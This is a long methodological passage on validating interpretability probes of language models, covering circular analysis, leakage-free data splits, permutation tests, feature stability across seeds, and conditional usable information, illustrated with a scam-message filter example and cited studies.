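Neuroscientists have the same problem when they select the responsive voxels in a brain scan, which may contain 100,000 of these small volumes. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the terms circular analysis and double dipping for selecting and evaluating with the same data. They demonstrated the danger on scans of people who looked at objects and judged either whether each was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then split the scans into odd runs, to train a classifier, and even runs, to test it. The classifier identified both the category of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy.

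The classifier did equally well when the team replaced the scans with random numbers. They had set the test runs aside only after using them to help choose the voxels. When they chose the voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object category was still about 75%. The circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect for category and produced a false one for task, and the two had looked equally good.

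Using strict statistics for the selection doesn't prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to two conditions. They located it by comparing the first condition with one that had no effect, and corrected properly for the number of voxels. They then used the same data to compare the two active conditions. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection had favoured voxels in which noise raised the response to the first condition.

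Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that all those papers were wrong, since some distortions may be small or affect only a side result. A researcher studying a language model makes the same mistake by using all the labelled messages to choose the 50 neurons that best separate them, then cross-validating a probe on those neurons with the same messages.

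### Keeping every choice inside the training data

The simplest remedy is to split the data into three parts before the search begins. The researcher fits the candidates on the training part, chooses among them on the validation part, and scores the winner on the test part. Before the test, the researcher has to fix the layer, the feature's index, the threshold and the sign. The sign is easy to forget, but if the researcher decides after the test which end of the scale means "scam", the AUROC can't fall below 0.5, and a useless feature averages about 0.55 on 50 scams and 50 legitimate messages.

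The test part can be used only once. A researcher who adjusts the method after a disappointing score and tests again is using the test part as a second validation part. The best of 20 useless dimensions tried this way would score about 59% on 100 examples.

A three-way split uses up a lot of data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples for a probe with 8,192 inputs, so it used nested cross-validation instead. It divided the examples into five parts and held out each in turn. A second round of cross-validation within the other four parts set the penalty on large weights, so the held-out part influenced none of the choices.

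Nested cross-validation measures how well a search procedure works. Each round may select a different layer or feature, so the average score doesn't measure how well any one of them works. To claim that a particular feature separates the categories, the researcher still has to test that feature, unchanged, on examples that weren't used to find it.

How much a looser procedure inflates the score depends on what it leaves open. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed every stage of six models of brain-wave recordings. They defined a selection penalty,

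π = maxₛ Mₛ(test) − Mₛ*(test),

where Mₛ is the score at stage s and s* is the stage with the best validation score. The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. Choosing the stage on the test data also reversed the comparison between the best stage and the final one in 9 of 36 cases. Some of the penalty may come from validation data that pointed to a poor stage, since π can't be negative whatever the cause.

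Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports a difference of only 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy when choosing among 12 layers. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so 12 layers give fewer than 12 independent tries. A search through thousands of distinct features is much more likely to find one that scores well by chance. *Represented but misread* (2026) scaled and rotated the activations before the inner round of cross-validation, a shortcut that uses no labels. Redoing these steps strictly lowered d′, a measure of separation in standard deviations, by 0.03 on average.

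### Keeping near-copies together

A test example is not new if the training data contain a near-copy of it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset with two versions of each question, one with conflicting information and one without. Splitting the rows at random often put one version in the training data and the other in the test data. Accuracy at one layer was then 0.244, far below chance, because each such test row closely resembled a training row with the opposite label. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 0.56.

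Copies with the same label can inflate the held-out score when they fall on both sides of the split. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control experiment on two models trained on random, unrelated data. A probe should have found nothing, but its AUROC was close to 1 because short or templated responses had produced identical activations, and copies had ended up in both the training and test data. The researchers prevented this by assigning each cluster of duplicates to a single fold.

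The held-out data can overlap with the data used in the search even when no example appears in both. Suppose a probe is meant to detect a model's errors on questions about famous people. If the researcher splits the data by question, the same person can appear in both parts, and the probe may score well partly by recognising people the model often gets wrong. Splitting the data by person removes that advantage.

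Which examples to keep together when splitting the data depends on where the dimension is supposed to work. A scam filter will receive messages from new senders, so all the messages from one sender belong in the same part of the split. Generated data should be split by template, and minimal pairs should always stay together. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) uses whole topics absent from training to test probes for common misconceptions. If sender and template both matter, any two messages that share either one should go in the same group, although this may leave only a few large groups.

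### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

A held-out score of 62% can still be luck. A permutation test estimates how likely that is by running the same search on data with nothing to find. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats every step from choosing the layer to scoring the held-out examples, and records the score. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + B).

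Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator. If the labels are meaningless, the real score is one more random score and is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. Without the added 1s, the p-value can be zero. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

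*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the formula with 100 shuffles. A probe that separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people had an AUROC of 0.860. No shuffle matched it, so p = 1/101, or 0.0099, the lowest value that 100 shuffles can give. Another probe separated Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUROC of 0.670. Nine shuffles did at least as well, so p = 10/101, or 0.099, even though the AUROC looks better than chance.

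If the researcher reports the best layer's score, the comparison with shuffled labels has to use the best layer from each shuffle too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that with shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached between 0.497 and 0.622, depending on the model and the style of text. The scores with the real labels, 0.71 to 0.77, were clearly higher. However, a best-layer score of 0.60 would look convincing next to the 0.488 average, even though shuffled labels can also produce a best-layer score that high.

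A common shortcut is to resample the test examples without refitting the probe, but this ignores chance variation in the fit. In simulations with no real effect, Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found that this shortcut gave false positives up to 8.7% of the time at a nominal 5%, while shuffling the labels and refitting gave 2.0% to 2.5%. Refitting can be fast with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, because its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. Braun computes that matrix once and reuses it for every shuffle.

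Shuffles must preserve the structure of the data. If several recordings come from each patient, the researcher shuffles patients. With minimal pairs, the researcher tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels. Shuffles must also preserve the association between the labels and any rival explanation, such as whether a message contains a link. An unrestricted shuffle destroys that association, so a dimension that only detects links would pass the test easily. If the researcher shuffles the labels separately among urgent messages with links and those without, links predict fraud equally well in every shuffle, and a dimension that only detects links does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

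Another check is to run the entire procedure on random features and count how often it reports a discovery. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses this check because the usual formulas assume that scores are independent of the labels. Cross-validation violates that assumption because each probe is trained on the labels in the other folds.

### When the categories come from the same data

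So far the labels have come from outside the representation, such as from a record of which messages were fraudulent. Sometimes a researcher instead runs a clustering algorithm on the activations, gets two clusters, and reports a dimension on which they differ. This difference isn't evidence of two categories, because clustering algorithms divide data even when it comes from a single population.

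A difference in means between two groups can persist in held-out data even when the groups aren't real clusters. If a variable follows a single bell curve and is split at its mean, the upper half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.8 below, a gap of 1.6. New values split at the same point will show about the same gap. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated data with no real clusters, clustered a training set, and assigned test points to those clusters. An ordinary test for a difference in means still gave far too many false positives.

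Their remedy is selective inference. It takes account of the search by calculating

p = P(a difference at least this large, given that the algorithm found these clusters)

on the assumption that the true means are equal. To find out which differences are possible under that condition, Gao and colleagues work out what the algorithm would do if they moved the two clusters closer together or further apart. In one example, the centres were 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance from 2.8 upwards. An ordinary test compares 4 with all distances from zero, whereas the selective test compares it only with distances of at least 2.8, among which 4 is much less surprising. To make the calculation feasible, they also hold other aspects of the data fixed, which can make real differences harder to detect. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature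 after clustering* (2023) extends the method to one feature at a time.

Data thinning splits each observation instead of the set of observations. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times and a coin toss assigns each spike to one of two copies, giving 11 and 9. If the original count followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random events, the two copies are independent, so a researcher can find clusters in the first and test them on the second. For a normally distributed value x with variance σ², *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) draws the first part from a normal distribution with mean εx and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², where ε is the share of information that part should receive. The second part is x minus the first.

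The method depends on knowing σ². If the researcher uses a wrong value v, the covariance of the two parts is ε(1 − ε)(σ² − v). When v is too small, the parts are positively correlated, and some of the noise in the first also appears in the second.

Both remedies suit spike counts or gene counts better than language model activations. Gao and colleagues also assume normally distributed noise, but an ordinary language model produces essentially the same activations each time it reads the same text, so it's unclear what the noise would be. Getting outside labels is usually easier. If one cluster contains most of the fraudulent messages, the researcher can test that relationship on held-out messages with a standard test.

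### How many confounded examples the test needs

The number that matters is the number of held-out examples in the confounded group, because the others don't test the claim. If a share p of n independent examples is correct, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true accuracy:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Correct | 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
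| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

In the message filter example, 100 of the 1,000 messages were urgent. If the researcher keeps a fifth of all messages for the test, it will include only about 20 urgent ones, and getting 18 of them right would be compatible with a true accuracy of 70%. To test on 100 urgent messages, the researcher would need 5,000 messages in total or would have to collect extra urgent ones. The ten messages that either contain links or are fraudulent, but not both, need a separate calculation, and even nine correct answers would leave the accuracy on them very uncertain.

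These intervals are too narrow if the examples are related. Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%. If each sender contributes m messages and correctness has a correlation of ρ between answers for the same sender, n messages give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten messages from each of ten senders and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 messages are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the interval around 90% widens to 73% to 97%.

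### Whether another search would find the same dimension

A dimension can do well on held-out data even if a second search would have chosen a different one. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, investigated an earlier claim that a small set of neurons signals when a language model is making something up. They trained a probe on 348,160 neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. The probe kept between four and nine neurons, depending on the set of questions. Its AUROC on held-out answers was 0.974 for biomedical questions, 0.811 for trivia and 0.628 for questions from web searches, so it did detect made-up answers, though only weakly for the web-search questions.

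The choice of neurons was much less reliable. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps depends on small chance differences in the sample. Of the 22 selected neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. They also repeated the selection on random resamples of the training data. The average overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was 0.47 for trivia, so two sets of ten would share about six. A probe with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons ranked at most a quarter of the L1 probe's neurons among its top choices.

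No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, yet the trivia probe reached an AUROC of 0.868 on the biomedical questions. The information that separates true from invented answers was evidently spread over many correlated neurons, and each search selected a few of them. Cavus and colleagues conclude that detecting a behaviour and locating it are separate claims. Their cut-offs are rules of thumb, and resampling always changes some of the selected neurons, but an overlap of 0.47 is hard to reconcile with a claim that these particular neurons are special.

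*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes a stricter search. It added a small penalty that tends to keep correlated neurons in the model together, then kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of resamples. No neuron passed this threshold under the null distribution, so the ones it kept were probably not selected by chance. The threshold can also discard good neurons. If each resample selects only one of two near-identical neurons, each neuron may appear in only half the resamples, and both will fail.

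The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They matched the features one to one and counted matched features as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Only 30% were shared for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one of about 32,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Some of the unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still be absent from a run with a different seed.

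Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement with smaller dictionaries. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Together, however, they spanned much the same subspace in every run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

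A held-out score still applies to the exact feature the researcher tested, even if that feature is unstable, but instability weakens any claim that the feature is a natural unit of the model. To test that claim, a researcher can train a second autoencoder, find the feature that most closely matches the original, and check whether it also separates the confounded group. If it doesn't, a probe on several related features may still succeed in both runs, which would support a claim about the region they span.

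Validation should vary the wording of the prompts as well as the samples and seeds. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness depended so heavily on prompt wording that resampling the tasks alone would have made them look far more stable than they were.

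## Measuring what the dimension adds to the existing ones

A dimension can score well on held-out data and still only repeat information in the existing dimensions. To test whether a new dimension separates categories that the existing ones leave ambiguous, a researcher has to measure how uncertain the category is given the existing dimensions, and how much adding the new one reduces that uncertainty.

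### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a category Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Two equally likely categories have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In the running example, 110 of the 1,000 messages are scams, so the entropy is 0.500 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y | E), is the uncertainty that remains on average once someone knows the existing dimensions E. To calculate it, one takes the entropy among the messages that share each value of E and weights it by their share of the total. Conditional information is the further reduction that the new dimension D brings:

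I(Y; D | E) = H(Y | E) − H(Y | E, D).

It is never negative, and it is zero when D says nothing more about the category to someone who knows E.

In the message filter, E is urgency. Of the 900 calm messages, 60 are scams, which leaves 0.353 bits of uncertainty about whether each one is a scam. Half of the urgent messages are scams, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each. The average is 0.9 × 0.353 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.418 bits.

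Dimension A sorts 90 of the 100 urgent messages correctly. A 10% chance of error has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so A removes 0.531 bits of uncertainty per urgent message. It has no reading for calm messages, so it removes an average of 0.053 bits per message over all messages. Dimension B flags 50 of the 900 calm messages, all of them scams. Of the 850 it does not flag, 10 are scams. No uncertainty remains about the flagged messages, and 0.092 bits remain for each unflagged one.

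| | All 1,000 messages | 900 calm messages | 100 urgent messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty given urgency | 0.418 | 0.353 | 1.000 |
| Removed by A | 0.053 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Removed by B | 0.240 | 0.266 | 0 |

On average B adds more than four times as much information as A, yet it does nothing for the messages that urgency leaves open. The reason is that conditional information is itself a weighted average:

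I(Y; D | E) = Σ P(e) I(Y; D | E = e).

The confounded group makes up a tenth of the messages, so it gets a tenth of the weight in the average. The accuracy of a whole filter and the usual clinical measures of what a new test adds also average over everyone. Anyone who claims that a dimension resolves a particular confusion therefore has to measure the dimension's information inside the confounded group.

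With a single yes-or-no dimension, the ambiguous examples are obvious. With many continuous dimensions, a researcher can fit a probe to the existing ones and select the examples to which it gives a probability between, say, 30% and 70%. Selecting the examples the probe got wrong would be a mistake, because its accuracy on those is zero by construction, so even a coin toss would look like an improvement of 50 percentage points.

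### Estimating the bits from held-out examples

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so in practice the researcher fits one probe to the existing dimensions and another to the existing dimensions plus the new one. If q is the probability that a probe gives to the correct category, the gain on a single held-out example is

log₂ q(y | E, D) − log₂ q(y | E),

and the average gain estimates the conditional information. Single gains can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the version of this measure without E, notes that a negative value means the model would have done better to ignore the input.

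For the 90 urgent messages that A gets right, the probability of the correct category rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits. For the ten it gets wrong, the probability falls to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average gain is again 0.531 bits. The estimate is rather noisy because a few large losses offset many small gains. With 100 messages, its 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.72 bits.

Overconfidence also lowers the estimate. If the probe assigned 99% probability to the category A indicated and made the same ten errors, the gain would be 0.32 bits. At 99.9%, the gain would be almost zero, although the probe would still sort 90 of the 100 messages correctly. A low or negative result may therefore reflect a badly calibrated probe, so the researcher should adjust the probabilities using validation data before concluding that a dimension adds nothing.

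### Information that a probe can use

A layer's activations determine the value of every direction and sparse autoencoder feature in that layer. So if the existing dimensions E are the whole layer, a new dimension D from the same layer adds zero bits of conditional information, however useful it is.

This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on data can increase its mutual information with anything else. (Mutual information is conditional information without the E.) The theorem assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but no ordinary reader would call the two equally informative. *Conditional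 probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) adds that a code which gave every sentence its own arbitrary number would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's representation. Mutual information therefore doesn't increase when a representation makes something easier to read.

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a chosen family of predictors, V, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

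H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y),

where f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true category y after seeing x. Usable information is the reduction in this quantity when the predictor may see x:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ stands for no input. The family has to include predictors that ignore their input, which a linear probe can do by setting weights to zero. This condition guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information, and if V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of normally distributed noise, it is proportional to the share of variance they explain.

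Under this definition, decryption does create information, since it turns text that the family cannot use into text that it can. *Data Checklist* (2024), which bases its dataset tests on usable information, describes a feature the same way, as making existing information more usable without adding to it.

How much a new dimension adds depends on which dimensions count as existing. Suppose E is the whole layer h, and D is a direction in it, v·h. A linear probe on both computes w·h + c(v·h), which equals (w + cv)·h. A linear probe on the layer alone can compute the same thing, so the direction adds nothing for a linear probe. A sparse autoencoder feature is zero over part of its range, so it is not a weighted sum of the layer's values and may add usable information for a linear probe. If E is only the urgency score that the filter reads, either kind of dimension can add a great deal. A claim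 that a dimension "adds information" should therefore name both the existing dimensions and the kind of probe.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues extended usable information to several inputs and turned it into a procedure that they call conditional probing:

1. Choose the existing representation E, the new one D, the property Y and a family of probes.
2. Train a probe on E and D joined end to end.
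3. Train a second probe of the same kind on E joined to a list of zeros as long as D. The zeros stand for not knowing D, and any other constant would do.
4. Test both on held-out data and subtract the second probe's performance from that of the first.

If performance is minus the average loss in bits, the difference estimates H_V(Y | E) − H_V(Y | E, D), the conditional usable information.

The more common method, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, trains one probe on D alone and one on E alone, then subtracts E's score from D's. It gives misleading results when D and E contain different parts of the answer. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates this with a hypothetical example about parts of speech. A probe given each word without its context labels 75% of the words in a sentence correctly. It fails on "record", which appears as both a noun and a verb,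 because it must give both uses the same label. A second representation contains the part of speech only where it is not the usual one for that word. A probe on this representation alone labels 25% of the words correctly, so baselined probing scores the representation at minus 50 points, which makes it look worthless. A probe given both representations labels every word correctly, so conditional probing scores the second one at plus 25 points.

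Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, a language model whose input layer encodes each word in isolation and whose two later layers take in context. Earlier researchers had found part of speech easier to read from the first contextual layer than from the second. With the input layer as E, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the gap between the two layers had come from information about the word itself, which the input layer still contained.

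The effect was larger in RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers. The table shows how many bits of information about part of speech each method attributes to four of these layers, calculated from the losses that Hewitt and colleagues report.

| Layer | Baselined probing | Conditional probing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

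With baselined probing, a fifth of the gain disappears between layers 4 and 12, but almost all of it remains with conditional probing, and what fades is mostly information that the input layer could have supplied. For named entities and sentiment, however, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, tested whether the later layers keep the information about ambiguous words such as "record". In seven BERT models for different languages, they scored words with their usual part of speech separately from words with an unusual one. Conditioning on the input layer moved the best layer deeper for both groups, from 3.6 to 7.3 on average for words with their usual part of speech, but only from 6.1 to 7.6 for words with an unusual one. Most of the shift therefore came from words on which the input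 layer was already a good guide. The best layers varied a lot between models, and Kunz and Kuhlmann measured accuracy with a small neural network, while Hewitt and colleagues measured bits with a linear probe, so the two experiments don't match exactly. Still, you evidently couldn't tell from the overall gain which words had produced it, just as you couldn't tell from the average over 1,000 messages that B had no effect on the urgent ones.

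Grouping every occurrence of "record", as noun and as verb, would test whether a dimension resolves an ambiguity more fairly than Kunz and Kuhlmann's split does. Their split separates out words with an unusual part of speech, which are roughly the cases that a guess based on the word alone gets wrong. A probe could improve on those cases just by giving unusual labels more often, while getting more of the usual ones wrong. For the same reason, a test of dimension A needs the urgent legitimate messages as well as the urgent scams.

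### Adding a rival to the existing dimensions

A gain in bits is evidence that the new dimension separates fraudulent urgent messages from legitimate ones, but not that it tracks fraud itself. Among the urgent messages, the presence of a link matches fraud 90% of the time, so a dimension that detected only links would also remove 0.531 bits of uncertainty. A simple check with conditional probing is to include the presence of links among the existing dimensions and measure how much the new dimension still adds.

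Knowing whether an urgent message has a link leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about its category. If A is a link detector, adding it removes none of that uncertainty. If A detects fraud and makes its errors independently of links, the two agree on 82% of messages, where they are almost always right, and disagree on 18%, where the two categories are equally likely. This leaves 0.258 bits of uncertainty, so A adds 0.211 bits. That is clearly more than zero, but less than the 0.531 bits A would provide without links, because links already supply much of the same information.

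This calculation still requires test data in which the rival and the category do not always occur together. If every urgent scam had a link and no legitimate message did, links would leave no uncertainty for a new dimension to resolve, and the result would be zero for any dimension, even a perfect fraud detector.

### A dimension that is useless alone

Some dimensions are informative only in combination. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, the exclusive-or, in which the result depends on whether two coin tosses differ. Suppose the existing dimension records whether an urgent message claims to come from a colleague, and the new one records whether its address belongs to a colleague. Suppose also that the four combinations are equally common, and that a message is a scam exactly when the claim and the address don't match.

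| Claims to be from a colleague | Comes from a colleague's address | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Legitimate |
| No | Yes | Scam |
| Yes | No | Scam |
| Yes | Yes | Legitimate |

Half the messages from a colleague's address are scams, and so are half the others, so the new dimension alone provides 0 bits about the category and has an AUROC of 0.5. The claim alone also provides 0 bits, but the two together determine the category, so the new dimension's conditional information given the claim is 1 bit. A researcher who screens candidate dimensions one at a time would discard this one, and baselined probing would give 0 − 0 = 0.

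Conditional probing with a linear probe also misses it. The probe computes a score a + bE + cD. The scores of the two kinds of scam add up to 2a + b + c, and so do the scores of the two kinds of legitimate message, so both categories have the same average score whatever the weights. In logistic regression, a score on the wrong side raises the loss more than an equal score on the right side lowers it. The probe therefore does best by giving every message a probability of one half, and the estimated gain is zero.

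A probe with the product E × D as a third input would recover the full bit, as would a small neural network. Fitting a separate linear probe for each value of the existing dimension also works. Among messages that claim to come from a colleague, a colleague's address indicates a legitimate message, and among the rest it indicates a scam, so a linear probe succeeds within each half. Restricting the test to the confounded group as a whole isn't enough, because here that group contains both halves.

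A more flexible probe can find a smaller gain. In the subtraction code h = f₁ − f₂ with rare features, a new dimension that encodes f₁ directly would add a lot for a linear probe, which recovers f₁ poorly from h, and little for a nonlinear one. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, point out more generally that two representations can differ for a restricted family of predictors and be equivalent for a richer one. Flexible probes also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of usable information typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, but with a larger constant for more complex families. Reporting the gain for a linear probe and at least one nonlinear probe is sensible, because comparing them indicates whether the dimension adds information or makes existing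 information easier to extract.

### Whether the gain could be chance

When there are few existing dimensions, the traditional test compares two nested models, meaning that the larger contains the smaller as a special case. One logistic regression uses E, and the other uses E and D. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods (using natural logarithms) on the data used to fit them. According to Wilks' theorem, if D adds nothing and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each added dimension.

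The test statistic is a rescaled version of the gain in bits. With n examples, it equals 2n × 0.693 × the average gain on those examples. For A on 100 urgent messages, that is 2 × 100 × 0.693 × 0.531 ≈ 74, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. This comparison assumes that the researcher found A using other messages. A dimension that sorted only 60 of the 100 messages correctly would also pass, with a gain of 0.029 bits, as would one that sorted 51% of 10,000 messages correctly. A significant result therefore does not show that a dimension resolves much of the ambiguity, so researchers need to report the size of the gain alongside the p-value.

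The theorem fails when there are many existing dimensions. In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) simulated 4,000 examples with 1,200 variables, none of which had any effect. The statistic was about 1.5 times too large, enough to raise a nominal 5% false positive rate to about 11%. With 500 examples and 200 variables, Candès and colleagues found rates of 17% to 19%. Once there are more than half as many variables as examples, the model usually has no finite solution, because some boundary perfectly separates even random labels. A language model's activations often have thousands of coordinates, so the test suits a short list of features much better than a raw layer.

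Candès and colleagues proposed the conditional randomization test, which works with any probe and any measure of performance. Instead of modelling how the category depends on the dimensions, the researcher models how the new dimension depends on the existing ones. The steps are:

1. Calculate the gain from the real data.
2. For each example, draw an artificial value of D from its distribution given E, without looking at the category.
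3. Refit the probe with the artificial values and calculate the gain again.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with the artificial gains in place of the scores from shuffled labels.

If D adds no information about the category beyond E, its real values are one more draw from the distribution that produced the artificial ones. For the message filter, each draw is a shuffle of A's readings among the urgent messages. Shuffled readings get about 50 right, nowhere near the 90 from the real ones. With continuous dimensions, the researcher has to learn the distribution of D given E, but can do so from unlabelled messages, which are easy to collect. If this model gives the artificial values the wrong relationship to the existing dimensions, the test can show a gain where there is none. Refitting the probe hundreds of times is also slow, though practical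 for a single dimension.

### A theorem about what no test can do

These tests all depend on assumptions, and *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that some assumption is unavoidable. If E is continuous and a test wrongly reports a gain at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data, then it also detects a real gain at most 5% of the time, which is no better than reporting gains at random at that rate.

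The proof hides the new dimension, A, inside the old one. It starts with data in which A adds information to an urgency score such as 0.7312. It then changes the score's tenth decimal place to record A's reading, giving 0.7312000001 or 0.7312000000. The changed score already contains A, so A adds nothing to it, and a valid test may report a gain at most 5% of the time. The changed data are practically the same as the original data, so a test that ignores such tiny changes will also report a gain at most 5% of the time on the original data, where A does add information. The full proof also covers tests that react to tiny changes, by considering many different ways of hiding the digits.

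The theorem does not apply if the existing dimension takes only a few values. A researcher can then test within each group of examples that share a value and combine the results, as with calm and urgent messages. For continuous activations, the researcher has to assume something about how the existing dimensions relate to the category or to the new dimension, and should state that assumption.

Shah and Peters suggest an assumption that is fairly easy to judge, namely that a regression can predict both D and Y from E reasonably well. Their test, the generalised covariance measure, multiplies the two prediction errors for each example:

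R = (D − predicted D) × (Y − predicted Y).

If D adds nothing, these products average about zero, and √n times their mean divided by their standard deviation approximately follows a standard normal distribution. This requires the product of the mean squared errors in estimating the two regressions to shrink faster than 1/n. For A on the urgent messages, both predictions are 0.5, so R is 0.25 for 90 messages and −0.25 for ten. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.15, which gives 10 × 0.2 / 0.15 ≈ 13.

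The test can detect a dimension only if its errors covary, on average, with those of the category. In the exclusive-or case, the covariance is 0.25 for half of the messages and −0.25 for the other half, so the average is zero. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) addresses this by replacing D with a fitted function of D and E together, which can capture the requirement that the claim and the address match.

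Usable information, which counts only what a given family of probes can extract, offers another way around the theorem. No linear probe can isolate the tenth decimal place of a score, so a digit hidden there doesn't count as usable information for linear probes. The claim that A adds information for linear probes, given urgency, is narrower, but researchers can test it on held-out data because Xu and colleagues have bounded the estimation error.

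## Comparing the score with random labels, random features and untrained networks

A new dimension can add information about held-out urgent messages even if the model has learned nothing about fraud. The probe may have memorised which senders are fraudulent, or the wording of the messages may be enough to identify fraud. A dictionary of 70,000 features may be so large that one was bound to fit the labels. Beating the usual baseline of 50% for two equally common categories rules out none of these explanations. A useful baseline leaves one of them possible but removes anything the model may have learned about fraud.

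### Random labels that a probe can memorise

A word such as "the" nearly always has the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise words can memorise their labels and apply them to new sentences, even if the representation contains no grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability by giving each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always be tagged as a preposition and "runs" as an adjective. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this control task, but a probe can still score well on new sentences by memorising the tags of words it saw in training.

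Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes each tag 95% of words correctly, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other scores 90%. Their selectivities are 25 and 5 points. The second probe's 95% is much weaker evidence about the representation, because that probe could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising.

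The random labels must be assigned to something that recurs. If every occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and the control would reveal only errors such as leaked test data. For the message filter, the researcher could give each sender a random label. A probe that recognises senders would then do well on new messages from the same people. If the data are split by sender, as described above, memorising senders no longer helps, so the control score falls to chance.

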